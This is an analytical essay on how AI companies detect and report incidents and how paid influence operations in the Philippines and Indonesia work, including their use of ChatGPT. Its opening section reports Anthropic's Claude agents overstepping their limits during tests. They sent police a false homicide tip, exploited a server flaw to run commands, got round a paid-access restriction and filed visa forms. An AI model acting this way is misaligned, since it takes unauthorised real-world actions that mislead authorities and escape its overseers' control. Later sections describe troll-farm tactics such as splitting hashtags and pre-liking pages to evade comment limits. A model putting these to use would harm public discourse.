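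The false homicide tip that Claude submitted did little damage. Philadelphia police found it marked as spam in the website's records, and it had never reached an investigator, according to The Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. That was 81 days after Claude had sent it.

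Most of the delay seems to have come before anyone at Anthropic knew about the problem. Mitchell (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that the discovery came more than two months after the event. If that is right, Anthropic took at most 19 days to pass the news on, and possibly much less. It was therefore slow to detect the problem and fairly quick to escalate it, the reverse of what OpenAI did with Van Rootselaar's first account.

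Slow detection is harder to excuse here than it was for Facebook. Anthropic was testing its own model, the text was in English, and the company could have searched its records thoroughly because no user's privacy was at stake. Apparently nobody was checking what the model did on live websites closely enough to notice a message to the police.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip as one of several such cases, some on federal, state and local agency websites. In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". It notified every agency involved, briefed the White House and said it was changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal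 Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Late detection can also let a mistake happen again. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, some in May and some in August. The report comes from a minor website and needs confirmation. If it is correct, Anthropic had about three months to notice the first batch and could have prevented the second.

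Claude's tip also matters for warnings from humans. Police will act on an AI company's referral only if they take it seriously. A vague, anonymous message from a frightened witness might look much like Claude's, and if models send many such messages, tip lines will have to filter more strictly and will miss some real warnings.

### What it costs to report more people

If AI companies told the police about every user who alarms a reviewer, as Tumbler Ridge might suggest they should, most of their reports would probably be false alarms, because very few people who talk about violence commit it. Suppose a company's reviewers look at 10,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and ten belong to people who will go on to attack someone. Suppose also that the company has a very good rule, which flags nine of the ten attackers and only 5 percent of everyone else. The company would then report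 nine people who would attack someone and about 500 who would not, so roughly 98 percent of its reports would be false alarms.

These numbers are invented, but the proportion stays bad under most realistic assumptions because attackers are rare. About 250 million people use ChatGPT a day, according to The Peak. Many of them write crime novels, play violent games or are angry at an ex-husband.

A false alarm may bring armed officers to the door of someone in a mental health crisis, and it gives the police private conversations that they would otherwise need a court order to read. O'Leary reasonably cited users' privacy as a reason for caution. People tell chatbots things that they have told nobody else. If they expect the company to pass these on, some who might have been talked out of violence, or into seeing a doctor, will stop talking, and the company will lose some of the warnings it wanted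 to act on.

Still, the privacy objection is weaker in a case like Van Rootselaar's, because OpenAI's software had already scanned her chats and its employees had already read them. The company only had to decide whether to show them to the police as well, and several people who had seen the chats thought it should. A company could also give the police just a name and a short description of the concern, and release the full conversations only if a court orders it to. This would not reduce the number of false alarms, but each one would reveal less private information.

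ChatGPT can also respond without involving the police, by trying to calm a user down or suggesting a local helpline, as O'Leary promised it would do more often. This is much less intrusive than calling the police, so a company can justify it on weak evidence, but it is unlikely to stop someone who doesn't want help.

### Who would hear about a user in Myanmar

The case for a low threshold depends on the police using reports to protect people. In Myanmar, where the army seized power in a 2021 coup, the police may use them to harm people instead. A villager who asks a chatbot how to defend a road against soldiers appears to be planning violence, and would meet OpenAI's criteria more easily as they become more flexible. Reporting the villager to the authorities could get the villager killed. But if the company reports nobody in Myanmar, it will also fail to report a man who plans to burn down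 a mosque.

The Philippines and Indonesia are less extreme than Myanmar, but neither is like Canada. Police in the Philippines took part in the killings of Duterte's drug war, and Indonesia imprisoned the governor of its capital for blasphemy. OpenAI's referral rule concerns violence, not religion, but officers who receive referrals through a direct line will also learn whom to ask about what other users have typed. BSR's interviewees raised a similar fear about a Facebook office in Myanmar.

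A sensible policy would therefore set the reporting threshold for each country according to who receives the report, and find other recipients where the police are dangerous. For Myanmar, these might include a UN office or a trusted local group that could warn the intended victims. This is at best a partial substitute, because such groups have no legal power to investigate anyone and giving them private chats raises privacy problems. To arrange it, OpenAI would have to talk to people there before an emergency. O'Leary promised direct police contacts for Canada, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have made a similar public commitment to Myanmar, the Philippines or Indonesia.

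Warnings from these countries also have to reach the companies. Outsiders rarely see a user's conversations with a chatbot, except where one such as Grok answers in public, so the people most likely to report a dangerous user are relatives or friends who have seen the chats. Local activists are more likely to notice a fault in the product, such as a chatbot that readily writes abuse about the Rohingya in Burmese. Schissler and Madden gave Facebook a similar warning in 2015. Removing one answer or banning one account would do little to fix such a fault, so the warning has to reach someone who can change how the company trains and tests its model.

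It is hard to find out whether an AI company would act on an outside warning. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how long it takes to answer such warnings or which languages its staff can read them in. Neither seems to have a public equivalent of Meta's Trusted Partner programme, which has serious delays but gives local groups somewhere to send warnings. An activist in Yangon who discovers a problem with ChatGPT today is in roughly the same position as Htaike Htaike Aung was with Facebook in 2012.

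There is no documented case of an AI company ignoring a warning from Myanmar, the Philippines or Indonesia, so the comparison with Facebook is only an analogy so far. Such a case would also be harder for journalists to find than Facebook's were.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Facebook had no deadline for answering a warning about Myanmar. AI companies now have some legal deadlines for reporting to governments, but these don't cover responses to the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026, and New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, specifies how many days they have.

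| Place | Deadline | What the company must report |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury | "Critical safety incidents", such as catastrophic harm or a loss of control that injures someone |
| New York (from 2027) | 72 hours | Similar incidents |
| European Union | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Serious incidents linked to the model |

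California's 24-hour rule would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. Harm counts as catastrophic under the law only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The shooting killed or wounded 35 people besides the attacker. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon or by acting without human oversight. Neither happens when a user describes a shooting to a chatbot and later carries one out.

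The European rules are broader, since a single death is enough to require a report if the model led to it directly or indirectly. If the shooting had happened in France, OpenAI might have had ten days to report it. But this duty begins only after harm has occurred, and in June 2025 nobody had been hurt. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what the worried employees wanted. It requires online services that store users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. The law was written mainly for social networks and web hosts, and how far it covers private conversations with a model is unclear.

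The Philadelphia tip shows another weakness in all these deadlines. They start when the company learns of an incident or establishes that one has occurred, so a company that fails to notice something for two months has not missed any deadline. Looking harder also gives a company more to report. The tip would have been too minor for California's law anyway, because it injured nobody.

The White House responded to the October disclosures by directing AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS. Cross reports that a new White House task force also demanded that the companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents. This demand could cover small incidents like the tip, but it would apply to what models do, not what their users are planning.

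None of these rules would do much for people in Myanmar, the Philippines or Indonesia. California's law does not exclude disasters abroad, but the company would report them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and European reports go to authorities in Europe. Nothing requires the company to warn anyone in the country where the harm is happening. The laws also focus on incidents, but the hatred on Facebook in Myanmar grew over years from thousands of posts, few of which would have counted as an incident on their own. The European definition of an incident includes violations of fundamental rights, but only rights that EU law protects, so a chatbot that helped spread hatred of the Rohingya in Burmese would probably fall outside it.

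## Paid influence operations in the Philippines and Indonesia

People in the Philippines and Indonesia made a living by running fake accounts for politicians and other clients, and Facebook's reviewers could rarely spot their posts just by reading them. When Facebook removed one of these accounts, its owner had a financial reason to open another.

### How a Philippine campaign works

Much of what outsiders know about paid influence operations in the Philippines comes from two media scholars, Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes. Between December 2016 and December 2017 they interviewed 20 people who worked in the trade: six strategists from advertising and public relations, five anonymous influencers and nine people who ran fake accounts. They started with acquaintances in advertising and asked each person to introduce them to others. They also followed more than 20 Facebook groups, pages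 and Twitter accounts. Some interviewees gave them passwords to fake accounts, so the scholars could compare what people said with what they had posted.

The researchers promised to hide names and campaign details so that people would talk, which means nobody else can check the interviewees' stories. They also started their search among friends in advertising, so they were likely to find advertising people at the top. Ong and Cabañes (2019) partly correct for this in their later work, *Politics and Profit in the Fake News Factory*, which also covers campaigns run by politicians' own staff. They found these to be the most common kind.

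A typical advertising-led campaign starts with a strategist, often an executive at a small local agency that also promotes household brands. The client may want votes or want a scandal out of the news. The strategist turns that goal into a few messages, a hashtag and a schedule. For an important fake account, the strategist also writes a manual describing the imaginary owner's background, temperament, daily routine and politics, because several workers may take turns running the account. One strategist was annoyed when the account of a supposedly well-educated young woman posted a beach photo with the ungrammatical caption "I'm so relax".

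The strategist then hires influencers, mostly people with day jobs in computing or marketing who anonymously run pages of jokes, celebrity news or inspirational quotes. Their pages have between 50,000 and two million followers. They rewrite the messages in their own style and post them at an agreed time. About ten influencers posting together can make a hashtag trend on Twitter. One strategist won a client by telling him to go online at six in the evening and watch a hashtag trend. If an opponent's hashtag is doing well, the influencers can promote misspelled copies of it, such as "h3art" for "heart", to split its supporters between the versions and lower its ranking.

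The lowest-level workers run the fake accounts. They post a set number of comments a day in community groups, on news sites and on rivals' pages to make the message look widely supported. If this works, real supporters join in and spread it for free.

The strategists had little use for bots, or accounts run by software. One dismissed them as stupid and easy to kill. Using people instead made the campaigns harder for Facebook to detect, because someone who writes jokes in Filipino slang all day doesn't behave like a machine. A genuine Duterte supporter who shares those jokes isn't breaking any rule.

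Ong and Cabañes give few exact figures for pay. Influencers' pay on a campaign depended on how many likes and retweets they got, and the best performer might also win the latest iPhone. Freelancers with fake accounts got a daily rate if they met their quota. Junior employees in a politician's office often got no extra pay.

CNA's *Trolls for hire in Philippines* (2022) describes a woman in her early thirties who worked full-time from home as a paid troll, with several SIM cards and a target of at least 150 shares a day. She didn't know who her bosses were and didn't want to know. If Facebook had caught her, it could have closed her accounts, but she couldn't have identified the client.

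### Four ways to organise the work

Ong and Cabañes sort these operations into four models, from the most political to the most commercial. They studied three directly but relied on news reports for the state-sponsored model.

| Model | Who directs it | Where the money comes from | What Facebook can take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored | The government's communications chief | Government funds | Accounts |
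| In-house staff | A politician's chief of staff | Government funds for incumbents, donors or own money for challengers | Accounts |
| Advertising and PR | An outside strategist | Politicians, parties and donors | Accounts and the influencers' followers |
| Clickbait | A company that follows the clicks | Advertising on Google, Facebook and YouTube | Accounts, followers and much of the income |

In the in-house model, a chief of staff expects junior employees to run fake accounts on top of their normal jobs, and lets them know that promotion depends on it. One young graduate seems to have resisted by doing the work badly. Her colleagues put suggestive photos on their accounts and collected 500 friends on each, while hers had 20.

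Facebook has the most power over clickbait companies because it supplies their readers and some of their income. The best-known of these companies is Twinmark Media Enterprises, which published celebrity gossip and political stories under lurid headlines. Twinmark may have earned as much as 400 million pesos (about 7 million euros) from Facebook and Google advertising in four years. Its writers, often recent journalism graduates, earned about 13,000 pesos a month, and other staff earned less than half that. The estimated revenue would have been enough to pay more than 600 writers throughout those four years.

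Former employees told the researchers that Twinmark had paid Mocha Uson, a prominent pro-Duterte blogger. Many people had assumed instead that Duterte's government was paying Twinmark, because the company published so much in his favour and Uson kept sharing its stories. Twinmark had tested stories about different candidates in 2016 and found that the ones favouring Duterte got the most clicks. It began selling its services to politicians only after the election.

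Shortly before the 2019 election season, Facebook shut down 220 of Twinmark's pages, 73 Facebook accounts and 29 Instagram accounts for spam and misrepresentation. The takedown followed an investigation by the Philippine news site Rappler, and the network had 43 million followers, according to the site's *About Don Kevin Hapal*.

### InfinitUs and the Chinese embassy

A marketing firm can do the same work for a foreign government. In April 2025 Francis Tolentino, then majority leader of the Philippine Senate, told a hearing that the Chinese embassy had hired InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, a firm in Metro Manila, to run a "social media army". According to Asia News Network's *Philippine senate inquiry brings up China-funded ‘troll farm’*, he described 330 Facebook accounts, 30 X accounts and a team of 11 but declined to release the contract.

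In December 2025 Rappler published details from the firm's internal documents, which mention 300 Facebook accounts rather than 330. Reports also differ on the price. Manila Bulletin's *Keyboard warriors for hire* (2025) reports payments of 930,000 pesos, while *Rewriting reality* (2025), the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism's review of the year, gives Rappler's figure of 3.7 million pesos (about $65,000). Four payments of 930,000 pesos would total 3.72 million, so the smaller figure may be one instalment.

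According to Rappler's documents, each worker had to maintain at least 20 accounts with different personalities, such as a teacher, a student or a construction worker, and produce 700 to 1,000 comments and shares a month. That is roughly one a day for each account, no more than many ordinary people post. A system that looks for unusually busy accounts would have missed these accounts.

Reuters' *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines* (2025) adds evidence from outside the company's files. The reporters spoke to two former employees and found Facebook accounts that had posted comments listed in a company report. Several had been active since late 2020. One, under the name "Vince Dimaano", praised China's Covid vaccine, shared negative articles about Western ones, and wrote that Filipinos should stop fighting China at sea. The company also created Ni Hao Manila,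 a news and culture outlet meant to look Filipino-run.

In November 2024, a progress report for the embassy described an "aggressive comment campaign" against Robert Ace Barbers, a congressman who supported laws strengthening Philippine maritime claims. Comments on his posts rose from several dozen to hundreds that month, and many accused him of crimes without evidence.

InfinitUs denies all this. According to Introvigne, in *Philippines China's Troll Army and the New Face of Influence Operations*, the company calls the contract a forgery and says that an embassy cheque shown in the Senate is real but was for something "legal and justified". Robles reported that the embassy has also strongly denied the accusations, and China's foreign ministry told Reuters that it doesn't interfere in other countries' affairs. The contract may be forged, but that wouldn't explain the former employees or the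 accounts. Meta confirmed that the accounts Reuters found broke its rules, but did not comment on who ran them.

These accounts were not very well disguised. One used a stock photo that its seller listed as a "handsome Asian man", and "Vince" reviewed businesses in almost the same words as two other accounts. Yet Meta removed them only after Reuters pointed them out, about five years after the first ones appeared. Reuters identified at least ten accounts, so if the firm really had about 300, most were never publicly identified.

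Like China, the United States has done this in the Philippines. Reuters had revealed a year earlier that the US used fake accounts there during the pandemic to turn people against Chinese vaccines.

### Saracen's price list

The Indonesian group Saracen put its prices in writing. After police arrested its leaders in August 2017, its 32-year-old chairman, whom they identified only as JAS, said that he had sent a proposal to a candidate for mayor of Pekanbaru, a city in Sumatra. He offered to produce stories attacking the candidate's rival. Kompas' *Hoaxes* reports that he claimed to earn 60 to 70 million rupiah per proposal for a month's work. Police found one proposal at his house for 72 million rupiah, then about $5,400:

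| Item | Rupiah |
|---|---|
| Content for websites and social media | 45 million |
| Buzzers | 15 million |
| JAS | 10 million |
| Journalists who would publish the material | 2 million |
| Total | 72 million |

The buzzers' share equaled about four and a half months' pay at Jakarta's minimum wage. Most of the budget went to producing the material, which suggests that Saracen was selling something more like a full advertising campaign than a batch of fake likes.

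JAS made his statements at a police office, so they need some caution. A proposal also doesn't prove that anyone accepted it. Police couldn't establish how much Saracen had earned, because they believed clients had paid JAS directly to avoid leaving a trail.

JAS also said he had broken into Facebook groups that disagreed with Saracen, renamed them, and used them to spread Saracen's messages. This gave him an audience that had joined for other reasons. One Saracen group had 135,744 members, and some of its 36 moderators were still posting publicly after the arrests.

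Saracen was only partly a business. According to JAS, it began with supporters of a candidate in the 2014 presidential election, who met in a Facebook group and then in person in Jakarta the following year. A member of another party told Kompas that he had heard of Saracen offering "branding on social media" and help against negative news, but had never been offered hate speech. A politician who bought the "branding" could later claim not to have known what it would include.

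### Volunteers, buzzers and an advertising budget

Reports about Indonesian disinformation often mention Saracen alongside several other groups that had different motives and methods. One is the Muslim Cyber Army, a network the authorities cracked down on in early 2018 for spreading hate speech. *Islamist Buzzers* (Seto, 2019) describes the network's members as paid workers who attacked the opponents of several politicians. But it mentions them only briefly, and the research was about other people, so it's weak evidence that most of the network worked for money.

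Seto spent over a year with buzzers of the Islamic Defenders Front, a hardline organisation that wants Islamic law in Indonesia. The Front led the rallies against Jakarta's governor, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, in 2016 and 2017. Seto interviewed 11 people and found that these buzzers acted mainly out of a wish to help and a sense of community. They made hashtags trend, kept in touch with sympathisers and persuaded them to repair broken links, hang banners in the street and come to rallies.

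These volunteers would have lost no income if Facebook had closed their accounts, and they could still have reached many of their supporters through mosques and neighbourhood groups. Seto therefore doubts that monitoring posts is enough. Their case shows that money isn't the only thing that brings banned users back, though we can't tell from eleven people in one city how common such volunteers are.

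Commercial buzzers are easier to understand because they work for whoever pays. Many of their posts are true or are opinions, and the only thing wrong with those posts is that readers don't know someone paid for them. Government agencies have also used buzzers, which makes it awkward for a government to regulate them.

In October 2019 Facebook removed a network that posted about West Papua, a region where many people want independence from Indonesia. Facebook linked it to InsightID, an Indonesian media company. Much of the material attacked the independence movement, though some pages appeared to support it. Many posts were in English, so they were evidently meant for foreigners as well as Indonesians. The network had spent about $300,000 on Facebook advertising, more than fifty times the price of Saracen's proposal. These purchases gave Facebook payment records that it would not have had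 for unpaid posts.

### Mafindo's volunteer fact-checkers

Indonesian volunteers also organised against hoaxes. Mafindo, the Indonesian Anti-Slander Society, grew out of a Facebook group where volunteers collected suspicious stories, and became a formal organisation in 2016. When a member posts a rumour, others look for the original photograph, the full video or an official statement. Mafindo then publishes the result on its website, TurnBackHoax. It later joined Facebook's fact-checking programme, so Facebook can add warnings to posts that Mafindo rates as false and show them to fewer people.

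Mafindo's local volunteers are much more likely than a distant reviewer to recognise an old photo or a misquoted sermon. But they can only check what they see, and many Indonesian rumours spread in private WhatsApp groups. Checking a story also takes longer than inventing it. Charles Honoris, a member of parliament, told Kompas that the hoaxes about him in 2017 had the same theme but different wording. Software may not recognise a reworded hoax as one Mafindo has already checked.

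Fact-checking also doesn't penalize the seller. If a client had bought a month of attacks from Saracen, correcting one story in the third week would have come after much of the damage, and Saracen could have written another. Many paid posts make no factual claim to check. "We should stop fighting China" is an opinion that plenty of real Filipinos hold, and a fact-checker shouldn't rate it as false.

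### What Facebook removed and what was left

Facebook's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour was a sensible answer to this problem. When the company banned Saracen in January 2019, its head of cybersecurity policy explained in *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Indonesia* (Gleicher, 2019) that it had acted on the accounts' behaviour, not their posts. This let Facebook remove paid propaganda without deciding whether each post was true, and apply the same standard to every party.

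But Facebook applied the rule late. It removed Saracen's 207 pages, 800 accounts, 546 groups and 208 Instagram accounts almost 17 months after police had arrested the group's leaders and newspapers had named it. The police had already done much of the slow work of proving that the hundreds of accounts belonged together. Outsiders also exposed Twinmark and InfinitUs before Facebook acted.

On 11 April 2019, six days before Indonesia's presidential election, Facebook removed another 234 accounts, pages and groups, some with connections to Saracen. About 1.3 million accounts had joined at least one of the groups, which posted about alleged election fraud and other political news. Gleicher says Facebook found this network through its own investigations, with some help from partners, so its detection had apparently improved. But less than three months after Facebook banned the whole organisation,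 part of what looked like the same operation was still reaching a large audience. It may have survived the first removal or been rebuilt afterwards.

Operators could recover because Facebook had removed only the cheapest part of the business. A strategist who loses 50 fake accounts still has the clients, the influencers' phone numbers and a day job at an agency. The client still has money and still wants to win the election. Facebook can't see their contract or fine either of them. A takedown is most likely to hurt the worker at the bottom, who has to make new accounts and may lose a few days' pay.

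Facebook had bans, new fact-checking partnerships and rules on political advertising in place for the 2019 Philippine midterm elections. Ong and Cabañes found that the paid influence trade still grew, and that online operators received a larger share of campaign budgets than before. Candidates on both sides used these operators. By 2025 the marketing firm Comm&Sense was promoting President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and other networks were attacking him on behalf of the Dutertes.

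Fake accounts are also easy to replace. In *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026), DFRLab, a research group that investigates influence operations, examined comments under posts by left-wing Filipino activists and found two separate operations, sometimes under the same post. One accused the activists of belonging to the communist insurgency. DFRLab has moderate confidence that an army unit or people connected with it were involved, and can't rule out that a private contractor did the work.

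The other operation was part of Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network that Meta has linked to Chinese law enforcement. It used the activists' comment sections to attack Marcos. Two of its profiles carried the logo of a shop on Telegram that sells Facebook profiles. If an operator can buy 50 new profiles whenever Facebook deletes 50, a takedown costs only as much as the replacements.

Some activists tried to protect themselves by limiting comments to people who had followed their page for some time. The fake profiles got around this by liking the page in advance. DFRLab thinks Facebook could easily have detected the hundreds or thousands of profiles that reacted to posts in a coordinated way. That is probably true of the crudest fake profiles, but real activists also share links in a group chat and ask everybody to like them, so a strict automatic rule would block some real activists too.

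Takedowns may still have done some good by pushing operators from large pages that people chose to follow into comment sections where most readers ignore them. Twinmark had 43 million followers when Facebook shut it down, and building such an audience again takes years. Two of the pages in the domestic network that DFRLab studied had fewer than 200 followers, and the network had to find readers on the activists' own pages. But there may be larger operations that nobody has found, and two networks years apart are not enough to measure a trend.

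A more lasting remedy would be to target the payments. Ong and Cabañes want election law to cover what politicians spend on social media, and want advertising agencies and influencers to regulate themselves. They prefer this to rules about what people may say, which a government could use for censorship. Facebook already requires buyers of political advertisements to disclose who is paying. One page connected with the domestic network in 2026 had an advertisement removed because it wasn't labelled as political. A correct label would have disclosed who ran the page.

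Unpaid posts have no such label. The Indonesian network that Facebook removed in April 2019 had spent a total of about $4 on advertisements, so a rule for advertisers would hardly have affected it. An election law could also cover strategists' fees, but it would need enforcement, and the politicians who would have to pass it hire these strategists.

### How much the campaigns changed

Critics of this research object that it gives paid trolls too much credit. Duterte's opponents had an obvious reason to blame his victory on fake accounts, because otherwise they had to accept that millions of people had wanted him. Ong and Cabañes themselves warn against blaming trolls for his win. Many Filipinos were angry that a small elite had kept running the country despite repeated promises of reform, and Duterte appealed to that anger. Twinmark chose to promote Duterte because stories in his favour were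 already popular, which suggests that some of the influence went from the public to the promoters.

The governor of Jakarta likewise had opponents before the misleading video appeared. Seto notes that the governor had evicted poor residents from several neighbourhoods where the Islamic Defenders Front was strong, and that the Front had long objected to a Christian governor. He led the early polls, so the video and the rallies may well have caused his defeat. But anyone could share the clip for free, and nobody has shown how many of his lost votes were due to paid buzzers.

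People in the trade also have a reason to exaggerate. A trending hashtag shows that ten influencers can manipulate Twitter's ranking, which a client can easily mistake for proof that they can win votes. InfinitUs sent the Chinese embassy progress reports on how active its "army" had been. But after about five years of fake accounts, surveys still found strong support among Filipinos for the alliance with the United States, according to Reuters.

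Even careful journalists sometimes assume that propaganda worked. PCIJ wrote that it had "paid off" by the end of 2025, citing a poll in which trust in Marcos fell and trust in Vice President Sara Duterte, the former president's daughter, recovered. The same article describes the largest corruption scandal in the country's history, which implicated officials at the highest levels. The scandal alone could explain the fall in trust in Marcos.

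So it's safest to treat the effect of these campaigns on elections as unknown. It was probably smaller than the sellers claimed, but even a small effect could change the result of a close race.

But some of the harm doesn't depend on votes. In the Philippines, a public accusation of communist sympathies often comes before harassment or violence, so activists could be in danger from the comments DFRLab found even if those comments persuaded few voters. In April 2026, a year after the Senate hearing on InfinitUs, PCIJ (2026) reported that fake accounts and pro-Duterte influencers were spreading the Chinese embassy's attacks on PCIJ journalists, who had been investigating pro-Beijing influence operations.

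## The use of AI by paid influence operations

Paid comments about politicians are short and rarely need research, so a language model can write them easily. In 2025 OpenAI caught a Philippine marketing company using ChatGPT to write such comments and to do several other jobs that strategists and troll account operators used to do.

### The High Five operation

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links a group of ChatGPT accounts to Comm&Sense, the firm that was promoting President Marcos. OpenAI did not name a client or publish its evidence for the link.

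The operators gave ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics and asked which themes would suit the replies. They then asked for large batches of short comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer, in English or Taglish. Most of the comments praised Marcos or criticised Vice President Sara Duterte, whom some of them called "Princess Fiona", perhaps after the *Shrek* character. The operators also used ChatGPT to draft sales pitches and analyse statistics about the campaign.

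The pitches mentioned five TikTok channels that promoted Marcos' agenda. OpenAI found the channels and named the operation "High Five", partly after them and partly after the cheerful, emoji-filled comments. The channels had started posting in mid-February 2025, three months before the midterm elections. All five carried the same videos with different captions, and dozens of other TikTok accounts posted the ChatGPT comments under them. Those accounts had no videos, followed nobody and had at most about ten followers. On Facebook, accounts that typically had no friends posted comments under news reports.

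The operation posted thousands of comments. Most of those OpenAI found had no likes, replies or shares, and the rest had fewer than ten of each. The operators had told ChatGPT that they wanted to flood Facebook's comment sections, but for one report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN that received about 23,000 comments, they generated only several hundred.

The TikTok channels did better. Each had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers, and views per video ranged from under 100 to over a million. OpenAI treats these numbers with caution, since people who fake comments may also fake views. It banned the ChatGPT accounts, and the operators tried several times to return.

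### The jobs ChatGPT took over

| Job | In the older trade | In High Five |
|---|---|---|
| Winning clients | Strategist | The firm, with pitches from ChatGPT |
| Choosing themes | Strategist | ChatGPT made suggestions |
| Writing comments | Fake-account workers | ChatGPT |
| Making accounts believable | Strategist and fake-account workers | Hardly anyone |
| Supplying an audience | Influencers with up to two million followers | Five new TikTok channels |

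ChatGPT mostly replaced cheap labour. A worker on the monthly quota at InfinitUs would have needed three or four months to post 3,000 comments, and would have spent much of that time switching between accounts and keeping up each character. High Five largely neglected its characters. ChatGPT could have invented a hobby and a hometown for every account, so the firm probably didn't think this was worth the effort.

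ChatGPT did not provide the influencers, who had spent years gathering followers. But software may take over more of the work of running accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China who asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms and automatically manage their interactions there.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates influence operations on a scale that Ben Nimmo, a researcher who later joined the company, developed for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories:

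| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat its message |
| 5 | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

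OpenAI put High Five in Category 2 because it was active on both TikTok and Facebook but there was little evidence that real people had spread its material. If the million views on TikTok were genuine, this rating may be too low.

Investigators can apply the scale quickly because it relies on what is publicly visible. It measures how far a message travels, not whether anyone believes it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits for those that don't need wide exposure. For example, a threat that only one activist reads can still silence them. Another problem is that a call for violence that nobody sees gets the same top rating as a campaign that changes a law.

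### AI-made tributes to Duterte

In the same months, AI images of devotion to the Dutertes reached far more people than High Five's comments. Police had arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 on an International Criminal Court warrant. In *Soft imagery, alternate realities*, an investigation for the Philippine fact-checking site PressOne, Allauigan (2026) found 77 posts of AI-made "tribute art" to Duterte. The captions presented the pictures as real objects, either made by ordinary Filipinos from coconut shells or recycled items, or given by admirers in the Netherlands and Japan. One picture of "shell art" drew 290,000 likes and 15,600 comments on 5 May 2025.

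PressOne published its findings in June 2026, but its most successful examples date from May 2025, around the midterm elections. The only 2026 post for which it gives figures, a January video of Sara Duterte as a baby, had about a million views but only 68,612 likes. The findings don't show that the method was still becoming more successful. The method was in use before the arrest. Tsek.ph, another fact-checking project, examined an AI photo of a woodcarver beside a statue of Duterte that two pages posted in the first days of March 2025. On one page, the photo drew over 95,000 reactions within two days, and some commenters complimented the carver.

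Allauigan doesn't explain how the PressOne team chose its pages or how many posts it collected in total, and the posts with published figures are mostly ones that did very well. PressOne also doesn't report checking whether the likes came from real people. Its evidence of coordination is stronger, because two of the pages often posted identical images within minutes of each other.

PressOne did not identify a politician who paid for any of this. At least two of the pages earned money from Facebook's programme for people who make popular content, according to a website that tracks these payments. Another page sold pillows printed with the baby politicians and advertised a nappy brand. This resembles Twinmark's clickbait business, and Facebook could remove part of the incentive if it stopped paying for such images.

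### Why the images did better than the comments

The images appeared on pages that people had chosen to follow. Two of the pages PressOne monitored had 1.1 million and 723,000 followers. A follower could like a tribute in a second, and each like probably led Facebook to show it to more people. High Five's comments appeared under other people's posts among thousands of others, and the accounts that posted them had no followers to start this process.

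A Russian case is close to a controlled test of how much the account affects a tweet's reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. One got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The tweets' wording differed somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 2,600 to one.

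Later cases also suggest that operators need to reach an audience that someone else has built. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an Iranian group that wrote comments and articles with ChatGPT's help. The comments got little attention, but the group placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real publications by posing as seven journalists. One of the publications had almost two million Facebook followers.

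OpenAI exposed a Russian operation at the same time and rated it Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operation had set up a fake research centre whose employees in Latin America apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

In the Philippines, allies of Sara Duterte, including a senator and the mayor of Davao City, shared a video in June 2025 of two AI-generated schoolboys who called her impeachment politically motivated (Fortune, 2025). Nobody appears to have shown that the video came from a covert operation, but if it did, their sharing it would have been enough to place the operation in Category 5.

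The 290,000 likes don't measure how many people the images persuaded, since people who follow a page called Duterte News Info presumably liked Duterte already. The images may have kept supporters enthusiastic, or made him look more popular than he was, without changing anyone's vote.

### Cases from China, Indonesia and Myanmar

Chinese operators also used ChatGPT to attack Marcos. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a small network that wrote English posts accusing him of taking drugs and manipulating elections. Some posts included a video that the Philippine government had already denounced as fake and that OpenAI's models had not produced. Most posts got little or no response, and often the only replies came from the network's own accounts, so OpenAI rated the operation Category 2. Part of the network kept posting on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts.

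In June 2026 OpenAI found an account from another Chinese campaign, mainly about American technology and tariffs, that had shared some of the same images of Marcos. OpenAI does not consider this enough to prove that the two operations were connected.

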